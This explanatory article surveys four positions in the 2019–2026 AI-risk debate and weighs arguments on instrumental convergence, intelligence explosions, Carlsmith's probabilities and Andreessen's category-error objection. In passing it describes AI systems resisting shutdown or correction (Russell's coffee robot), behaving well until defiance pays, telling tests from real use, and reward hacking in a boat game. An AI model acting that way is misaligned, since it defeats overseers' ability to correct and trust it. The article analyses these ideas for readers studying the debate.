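# Four positions in the debate over AI risk, 2019 to 2026

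## What is in dispute, and the four answers

The debate over AI risk is about whether increasingly capable artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and how. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (2026), traces the question to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener in the mid-twentieth century, and adds that AI researchers largely ignored it for decades. It became a public dispute after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. By September 2026 The New York Times, in *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, could sort chief executives, senators and the president of the United States by the side they took. Some think AI may improve faster than people can control it. Others reply that such warnings go beyond the evidence, that the pressing danger lies in who gets hold of the technology, or that the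 fear rests on a misunderstanding of what kind of thing AI is.

### Terms

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and writes code. Such models power ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

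A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the strengths of the connections in a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly using examples. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce the weights. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and regulators like compute as a threshold because they can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do.

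Superintelligence means a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The stock illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. In misuse, the system does what it is asked, but the person asking intends harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug-design system that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

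Philosophers use "existential risk" to mean the threat of human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an irreversible dystopia. In the AI debate the term has become both narrower and vaguer. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and propose that existential risk should simply mean the risk of extinction. People in the field call a person's stated probability of such an outcome p(doom). Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the 99% estimate of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, that the figure is effectively zero. Experts who differ by that much are probably starting from different premises, not just reading the same data differently.

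### The four positions

The runaway-capability position is a claim about the future. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Nobody can specify exactly what they want from a machine, so a capable system may well end up with an objective that is subtly or badly wrong. Almost any objective gives a system reason to keep running, gather resources and protect the objective from change, a thesis called instrumental convergence. If AI also takes over the work of improving AI, each round of improvement may come sooner than the last, a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 and that others call an intelligence explosion. People who then noticed the mistake would be trying to correct a system that had reason to resist them and the ability to outmanoeuvre them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, have argued versions of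 this, as has the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and open letters brought it to a wide public in spring 2023. Its defenders ask different things of governments. Häggström wants them to stop the race to superintelligence as soon as possible, ultimately by international agreement, while others would settle for a slower pace or compulsory safety tests.

People who hold the premature-alarm position think that warnings about AI risk go beyond the evidence, now and for the foreseeable future, and that there will be time to respond. The position's most systematic defenders are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI could change a great deal, as electricity did, but they deny that it is becoming an autonomous entity beyond human direction, and they argue that controlling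 it does not require drastic policy. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute calls the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". This group thinks governments should avoid emergency measures and respond to harms as evidence of them emerges.

The access-control position concerns present risks. Much of the knowledge in a capable model is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist, for example, may ask the same question about a virus. Supporters of this position would therefore limit who can use or download the strongest models. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the worry about misuse to researchers such as Miles Brundage and Jonas Sandbrink. The position's most powerful advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026),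 he calls for mandatory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold, government power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks, and strong security around model weights.

The category-error view is about what kind of thing AI is, and it makes no prediction about timing. In its strongest form, it accepts that AI is powerful and may become much more so. It holds that organisms want to live, win or break free because natural selection made them that way, and that machines have no such history, however capable they become. On this account, people who fear that AI will turn on its makers are attributing an animal's motives to a tool. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the view its best-known statement in June 2023, and LeCun has long argued that a drive to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence. Andreessen has likened AI regulation to Prohibition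 and wants governments not to restrict AI development.

### Four questions that divide them

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public speakers' arguments about AI risk, counts 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral conclusions about existential risk. Much of the disagreement depends on four underlying questions.

| | Can AI have anything like goals? | Far beyond human level soon? | Would people notice and correct a failure in time? | Main danger: system or user? |
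|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway-capability | Yes, in the sense that matters | Quite possibly | Perhaps not | System |
| Premature-alarm | Not in a way that escapes control | Unlikely | Yes | Mostly users and institutions |
| Access-control | No answer needed | No answer needed | Not once dangerous weights are public | User |
| Category-error | No | Possibly, and welcome | Yes | User |

The dispute about whether AIs have goals is partly about what "goal" means. Bengio's and Yudkowsky's arguments require only a system that picks actions which bring about some result and tries another way when blocked. Andreessen denies that AI wants anything. They could both be right about the same machine, and the question would then be whether goal-directed behaviour without wants is enough to make a system resist correction. Häggström, answering critics who call AI a heap of soulless arithmetic, points out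 that the brain is a heap of atoms. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks simple parts cannot add up to intelligence, but it does not answer the category-error view, whose defenders can accept that AI is intelligent and still ask where the will to survive comes from. Specialists also disagree. Of the 111 Field surveyed, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own.

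The most informative documents on the pace of AI progress make no firm forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and describes it as neither here yet nor inevitable, though possibly closer than most institutions are ready for. Bengio and colleagues judge it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Bengio, who chaired that report, is among the best-known people warning of catastrophe, so a range that wide is worth taking at face value. It leaves the runaway-capability position possible but unproven, and it counts against confidence that there are decades to spare.

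Most may depend on whether people would catch a failure in time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that the dangers will not be sudden and that people will see them coming, and Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders agree in their 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security. But seeing the dangers coming depends on tests, which have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could pass unnoticed. People also disagree sharply about whether AIs could be switched off. Field asked respondents how far they agreed, on a scale of one to five, that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29, though the safety researchers were a small group, most of them from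 a single fellowship programme. Believers in access control see a different difficulty, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have already copied.

Whether the danger comes from the AI system or its user matters because the remedies differ. Restricting who may download a model does not protect against a misaligned model running inside the company that built it. If a user orders a model to do harm, making the model more obedient does not help and may make matters worse. Yet the same skill can add to both dangers. The ability to find flaws in software is useful to a criminal, and would be useful to an AI agent that had departed from its assigned task.

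### People who hold more than one

The table also shows why someone can hold more than one of these positions. A person who believes in access control need not take any view on machine goals or superintelligence, so they can combine it with almost any other position.

Amodei combines the misuse position with the runaway-capability position. His policy essay starts from misuse. He writes that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at attacking computer systems, had shown that the danger to cybersecurity was real. He expects biological risks to follow, and then "serious AI autonomy risks". The tests he wants the law to require also cover both positions, with loss of control and the automation of AI research on the list alongside cybersecurity and biological weapons. He would regulate today's models roughly as governments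 regulate aircraft, and allows that later ones may be more like nuclear material. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes the belief that doom is inevitable as both false and self-fulfilling. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) records the complaint that it is hypocritical to issue such warnings while selling the technology, which bears on his motives but leaves open whether the warnings are correct.

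Others have changed their positions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023. By mid-2025 he was describing technological change as gradual and manageable. In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that development should slow, according to The New York Times.

The sceptics' positions overlap too. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that both utopians and dystopians treat AI as "akin to a separate species", which is close to the category-error view, although their case rests mainly on how slowly technologies spread through society. At the Munk Debate of 2023, a public debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat, LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. The forum essay *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* (2023) points out that they had quite different reasons. LeCun thought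 the problems were technical ones that engineers would solve, while Mitchell doubted that AI could become such a threat in the near term and worried more about jobs and disinformation.

### Other maps of the debate

Mitchell's worries are close to those of the critics of present harms, the largest group that the fourfold division leaves out. Schneier and Sanders, a security technologist and a data scientist, call these critics reformers. The label covers people such as Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who object to biased policing software, to hiring systems that mark down women's résumés, and to the traumatic work that low-paid contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (September 2026), a guide to the factions, puts them under AI ethics and names the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Some of them would accept the premature-alarm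 position, because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from injuries that people are suffering now, but it would be odd to group them with those who counsel calm.

Schneier and Sanders divide the rest of the field into doomsayers and warriors. Warriors speak in terms of national security, whether about terrorists with dangerous tools or a race with China. Schneier and Sanders ask who would gain money or power if a given fear became policy. The four positions are deliberately defined without regard to who gains, since an argument can be sound and also profitable to the person making it. But a reader who ignored interests altogether would miss why particular arguments receive so much funding and airtime. The essay is partisan, as the word "doomsayers" suggests, and Schneier and Sanders say openly that they agree with the reformers.

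NPR's guide is better on politics. It distinguishes effective accelerationists and the "tech right", who want fewer restraints on AI, from a populist right whose complaints are about jobs, child safety and traditional values. This explains why Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both called for significant restrictions on AI at the same Washington conference in September 2026. Nobody could have predicted that alliance by asking people about machine goals. The guide is weaker on arguments. It separates "safetyists" from effective altruists, who belong to a philanthropic movement concerned with humanity's long-term welfare, largely by whether they campaign or provide the funding. As a result, it puts Hinton and Yudkowsky under different headings, although they warn of much the same thing.

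Häggström considers only people who already think AI is dangerous, and divides them by their reasons. One camp says AI is not intelligent enough, since it hallucinates and reproduces prejudice, and companies trust it with decisions it cannot make well. The other camp, which includes Häggström, says AI is rapidly becoming too intelligent. This division puts the access-control and runaway-capability positions together, because both concern AI that is dangerously competent, and Häggström's own example of such a system is Mythos Preview, whose immediate threat was misuse. It also explains, as the other maps do not, why the two camps have failed to unite. Both distrust the leading AI companies and want far-reaching regulation, so Häggström once hoped they would form a united front. He now doubts it, because people who think AI is overrated find it hard to campaign with people who think it is underrated.

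## Spring 2023: the case that AI could outrun human control

The runaway-capability position reached a wide public between late March and the end of May 2023, through two open letters and a famous scientist's departure from Google. The argument for it was much older. Different people had contributed parts of it over half a century, and the first of them thought the development he described would be good.

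### The premises

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), by I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, opens by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of a machine cleverer than any person. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would follow, because designing machines is intellectual work and such a machine would do it better than people. It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People have been arguing about that proviso ever since. Good also forecast that somebody would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

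Good (1962) also remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one, a difficulty that later writers often skip. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, and hoped there would eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. The difficulty remains, because an AI that cannot be sure what its successor will aim for has the same reason to hesitate as its human makers. Good had welcomed the prospect of an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later took it up as a warning in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and their institute's purpose became to reduce the risk that such an explosion would end in catastrophe.

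The warning depends on what goal the AI would pursue. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour they can measure, rather than by writing an objective into them. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race. That fault was harmless and obvious. The worry is that a similar gap between what developers reward and what they intend could arise in a system whose mistakes are harder to see.

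Melanie Mitchell hopes that a sufficiently intelligent system would understand what people had meant and do that. Swoboda and colleagues quote her saying she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), two years before his book *Superintelligence* made it famous. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He argues that almost any level of this skill could in principle go with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. For example, a program built to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, without changing its goal to winning.

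Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. He says it does not imply that giving a machine any given goal is easy. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. This is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees decency, but it does not show how likely developers are to build something indecent. A system trained on an enormous amount of human writing may be much closer to human values than a mind chosen at random from all possible minds.

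Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that systems with different final goals would tend to share certain sub-goals, including survival, a fixed objective, resources, greater intelligence and better technology. A system could pursue these without any urge to survive, so Bostrom avoids the word "drive" and compares them to filling in a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble later. Giving the system a modest goal wouldn't prevent this, because a system told to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything it valued.

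He allows more exceptions than popular versions of the argument do. An agent might alter its own goals so that others would trust it. It may have little use for more intelligence if it can get reliable expert advice, and it may not find expansion worthwhile if it has powerful rivals or lacks the technology to gather resources efficiently. He concludes only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these sub-goals.

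The last premise is that people could not correct the mistake. The most careful treatment of it is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up, whereas a capable system with a bad objective might try to avoid correction. Even so, he thinks correction could work. Early failures might lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban. He points out that countries have held back from human cloning and that accidents slowed the building of nuclear power stations.

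He also gives reasons why it might fail. Capabilities could grow too quickly for anyone to learn from the early failures. Safe methods might cost more than risky ones, so that cautious developers fall behind. Or a system with long-term objectives might behave well for years, until open defiance was worth the risk. This would require the system to know something about its own situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's premises, therefore includes the precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

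The conclusion could hold without some of these premises. Carlsmith puts little weight on an intelligence explosion and does not regard it as essential. Orthogonality need not hold for every conceivable goal, since one bad goal in a powerful system would be enough. But the argument does require that a system plans, that its objective conflicts with what people want, that power would help it achieve that objective, and that people fail to correct it. Without that last condition, the argument shows only that there could be accidents, some perhaps very damaging. An intelligence explosion matters mainly because it would leave less time for correction.

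### How fast the loop could run

A small calculation shows where people disagree about an intelligence explosion. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, that their ability at it takes 12 months to double the first time, and that each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before.

| k | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.4 months | 2.9 months | about 2 weeks | 39 months |
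| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 14 months | 25 months | 62 months | 26 years |

Ten doublings multiply ability about a thousandfold. The dispute is over k, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. At k = 0.7, the first three doublings take 12, 8.4 and 5.9 months, and the total time never exceeds 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, however many doublings follow. On paper, ability becomes infinite in month 40. At k = 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. At k = 1.2, ability still doubles without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last and the loop gradually weakens.

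The value of k depends on two opposing effects. Better AI amounts to a larger and more capable research staff, which speeds up the next improvement. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists write λ for how much extra progress a bigger workforce yields and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate is then proportional to ability raised to the power λ − β, so k = 2^(β − λ). When λ is larger than β, k is below 1.

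Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaging Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, they take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast better software alone is making training more efficient. On these assumptions, progress would be ten times faster than today within about 17 months of full automation.

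The figure of 0.76 is fragile because it relies on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve. As Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. Setting λ to 1 without changing β gives a k of 1.007, which means exponential growth with no explosion. That correction is too large, because a lower estimate of λ from the same data would probably come with a lower β. If the ratio between them stays fixed, k is about 0.82, which does imply an explosion, so the result depends on how far β falls along with λ.

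Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are uncertain. An explosion requires the ratio of λ to β to exceed 1, and the 90% ranges for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some of the apparent improvement in software may be due to more hardware. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which biases them in the opposite direction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion from earlier work, that runaway growth in software is plausible and worth preparing for but the evidence is inconclusive.

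The value of k would not stay constant either. At k = 0.7 the fifth doubling takes less than three months, but a large training run now takes three months or more. Ord calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time, and shows that ability cannot grow towards infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. A fixed generation time would still allow very fast growth, because each generation could improve on the last by a larger factor. Experiments could be another bottleneck. If they need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not sustain an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle whether experiments do need that much more computing power.

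The loop could still be dangerous despite these limits. Four doublings at k = 0.7 would take 30 months and multiply research ability sixteenfold, even if progress nearly stopped afterwards. But this calculation assumes full automation from the start, and Chan and colleagues write that the gains from automation so far fall short of what an explosion would need. The calculation also treats research ability as a single number, which some critics reject. Ord adds that models of this kind mostly describe more AI workers rather than cleverer ones, so they model an explosion in labour. The best-known forecast built on such a loop, *AI 2027*, appeared in 2025.

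### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith tried to estimate a single probability for the whole argument. He split it into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
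| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He published an estimate of about 5% in 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. The catastrophe he has in mind is permanent disempowerment, which may or may not include extinction.

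The method makes disagreement easier to locate, because someone who thinks 5% absurdly high can say which row is wrong. But small changes to the inputs change the result a great deal. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives a product of 12%, and lowering each by ten gives under 2%. Carlsmith's own tests with high and low values gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. The spread was far wider when other people assigned probabilities to the same six premises. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at less than one in a million, and Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, at more than three in four.

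A more systematic problem is what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to assign any premise a probability as high as 97%, so each extra premise lowers the product, and an author who wants a small number can get one by adding steps. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Someone who pictured a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage might rate the next step well above 40%. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. He recast the argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he adjusted his figures to be consistent. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding, which makes his product a lower bound, and that nearly everyone he discusses the subject with is already worried about it.

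The estimate is best read as a record of what one careful person believed and why. It should not persuade anyone who disagrees with the inputs, but it shows that a person can doubt every step of the argument and still arrive at a risk that few people would accept from a new aircraft.

### Two letters and a resignation

Two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than it for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the companies would not. Developers and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks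 on synthetic content, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced that Bengio had signed. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, and more than 31,000 people eventually added their names. Some may not have held the runaway-capability position, because the letter also raised propaganda and job losses, alongside the fear that nonhuman minds might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter did not call for a stop to AI, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that ordinary research could continue and existing products could remain on sale.

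Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter. No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training a successor to GPT-4, but he did not present this as agreement with the letter. Musk launched his own AI company that July. The letter did not stop training for six months, but it did make it respectable to ask for a pause.

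Hinton had not signed, but on 1 May 2023 he announced that he had left Google after a decade there. Swoboda and colleagues report that he left mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. Hinton rejected that account at the time. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He had once believed that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He asked companies not to scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. He is hard to dismiss as ignorant or self-interested, because he had helped to invent the methods he was warning about and had no commercial reason to exaggerate, though neither fact makes him a good forecaster.

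At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies that had ignored the call for a pause. The statement was easy for them to sign because it called for no specific action. Swoboda and colleagues note that the other signatories included academics, politicians and philanthropists who had no AI products to sell.

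Governments responded more to the general concern about AI risk than to either text, and no country adopted the pause. Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test models. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than the pause, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. That statement has gathered more than 134,000 signatures.

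### Near-certainty, or too great a risk

Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In Time that same week, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. He and Soares set out the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like the present ones, everyone on Earth will almost certainly die.

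Their case starts from the claim that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training selects for outward behaviour, and whatever preferences form inside may match the developers' target only under training conditions. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise pursue things its developers never intended, and that almost any such preference, pursued with enough power, would lead to human extinction. Developers would have only one attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. They illustrate this with a story about an imaginary AI called Sable. They want an international treaty to halt development, strict enough that nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced 2024 AI chips without monitoring.

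The moderate form of the argument uses most of the same premises but reaches a much weaker conclusion. Hinton has put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. Bengio and Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also consider the risk far too high to accept, and both are working on designs they think could be safer. Russell proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people switch them off. This form is much easier to defend. A good reason to doubt one premise is enough to answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because a chain of six premises yields 95% only if they average about 99% each. The same doubt hardly weakens Hinton's position, since he already assumes that the argument probably fails somewhere.

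Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that arithmetic. They think it is survival that requires many things to go right, from getting the objective right to every rival developer showing restraint, so the optimists should be the ones multiplying probabilities. This is a reasonable point about where to start, but it does not by itself show that each of those things is unlikely.

Some of the most useful reviews came from people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's concern. Clara Collier, in the magazine Asterisk, objected that the claim that developers get only one attempt depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to establish. If progress were gradual, developers would meet many weaker systems first and could learn from their failures. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar complaint, and added that Yudkowsky and Soares move too easily from saying that training will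 probably be imperfect to concluding that its result will be lethal. The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic to the argument than to the story about Sable. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, was scornful of the whole book.

Collier's objection is the strongest of these, and it again depends on the value of k. The moderate position does not require an intelligence explosion, because people may fail to correct even a slow-moving problem. But the near-certainty in the book's title is much harder to defend unless k is well below 1 and stays there for several doublings, and the estimates available in 2026 are not enough to tell whether it would.

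## June 2023: the objection that machines have no wants

A week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Marc Andreessen rejected the argument behind it without disputing any of its probabilities. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his venture capital firm, a16z, published on 6 June 2023, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He thought people who feared this had mistaken what kind of thing AI is.

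### Ryle's university

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the idea of a category mistake famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He imagined a foreigner who tours the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices of Oxford or Cambridge and then asks where the university is. The visitor assumes the university is another building, when it is the way everything he has just seen is organised. A longer tour would not correct his mistake, because the question itself is mistaken.

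This objection is ambitious because, if fear of a hostile AI is a category mistake, it makes no sense to ask how likely the danger is, and there are no probabilities to multiply in Carlsmith's table.

Ryle's account of the mind fits awkwardly with Andreessen's argument, though. Ryle introduced the idea of a category mistake to attack Descartes's picture of the mind as a ghostly thing inside the body that causes its behaviour. On Ryle's account, to say that a woman wants a drink is largely to say what she is disposed to do, such as going to the kitchen and trying a second cupboard when the first is empty. Anyone who accepts this cannot dismiss a machine's apparent goals just because no inner desire lies behind them. They could still argue that machines lack the rich pattern of behaviour that makes talk of wanting appropriate, but that is a testable claim about behaviour.

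### Andreessen's argument

Andreessen gives two reasons why AI has no wants. First, billions of years of natural selection prepared animals, including people, to fight for survival, and AI has no such history. Second, AI is mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". He concludes that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you", and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also complains that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong.

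The claim about control assumes that people will keep the control they have now, which is the point in dispute. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs points out that language models had already generated fake court decisions, along with assurances that they were real, though nobody had designed them to do so.

The point about evolution is better, and others have made it more carefully. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Social animals have that drive because dominance helped their ancestors survive and breed. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument.

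This objection is convincing within limits. It fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since if intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can also go with a complete lack of ambition. But the argument from instrumental convergence, that a system would seek power as a means to some other end, never relied on an evolved drive. Evolution could also matter indirectly. Developers train language models on human writing, which includes a great deal about ambition and self-preservation. A system that imitates people could imitate those traits without having inherited them.

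Andreessen wants companies to be free to build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open-source models. He accepts that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI, and would rely on existing criminal law and AI-powered defences to deal with them. Very little of this follows from the claim that AI has no wants, since governments set safety standards for toasters, which have no wants either. His case against regulation depends on other premises, mainly the "Baptists and Bootleggers" argument that sincere reformers end up serving firms that want protection from competitors.

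In August 2025, in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, a podcast conversation with James Ellis, Andreessen still maintained that AI is best understood as code. By April 2026 he had added an argument about the pace of change. According to the summary of his interview that month, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, he said that utopians and doomers both overestimate how quickly a messy world of eight billion people will change. This argument is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, and it could be right even if the category argument is wrong.

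### A chess program wants nothing and still wins

The main reply to Andreessen is that a system can be dangerous simply by behaving as if it were pursuing a goal, even if it doesn't want anything.

A traditional chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, and so on for several moves ahead. It scores each resulting position and plays the move that leads to the best score it can reach against good replies. The program does not want to win or fear losing, but it will move or defend its queen if you attack it, and it will find another line of attack if you block one. A player who assumed the program posed no threat because it had no desires would soon lose. A player does better to predict its moves by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance.

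Chess also shows how a sub-goal can appear without an instinct. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. No one programmed it to protect its queen, but it learned to do so because games in which it kept the queen tended to go better.

But no chess program will stop you from unplugging it, because it evaluates only chess positions. The example shows that a system can pursue a goal without wants, but leaves open whether such a system would ever resist the people in charge of it. To resist them, it would need a model of the world that included its own off switch and the people who might use it.

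Stuart Russell responded to this objection in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If someone nearby might switch it off, and the robot can disable that person first, its best plan for getting the coffee includes disabling that person, even though it has no hatred, survival instinct or interest in power. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards and no way to change it.

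LeCun may be right about engineers, but in his reply he accepts that a machine with no evolved drives could have a reason to resist being switched off, and he relies on people to design its objective well. The dispute is then about how hard that is and how careful companies will be under competitive pressure. These are questions of probability, which the charge of a category mistake was supposed to rule out.

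Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on science and technology, answered the other half of Andreessen's argument, the claim that people are in control. He noted that the engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear power station did not want it to melt down. People built, owned and operated the reactor, and they still lost control of it. His other example, the possible escape of a virus from a laboratory in Wuhan, is weaker because nobody has established that it happened. Chernobyl shows that a technology without wants can do terrible harm while people are trying to control it. But a reactor does not adapt when someone tries to shut it down, so the coffee robot is needed to support the further claim that such a technology might work against people's efforts.

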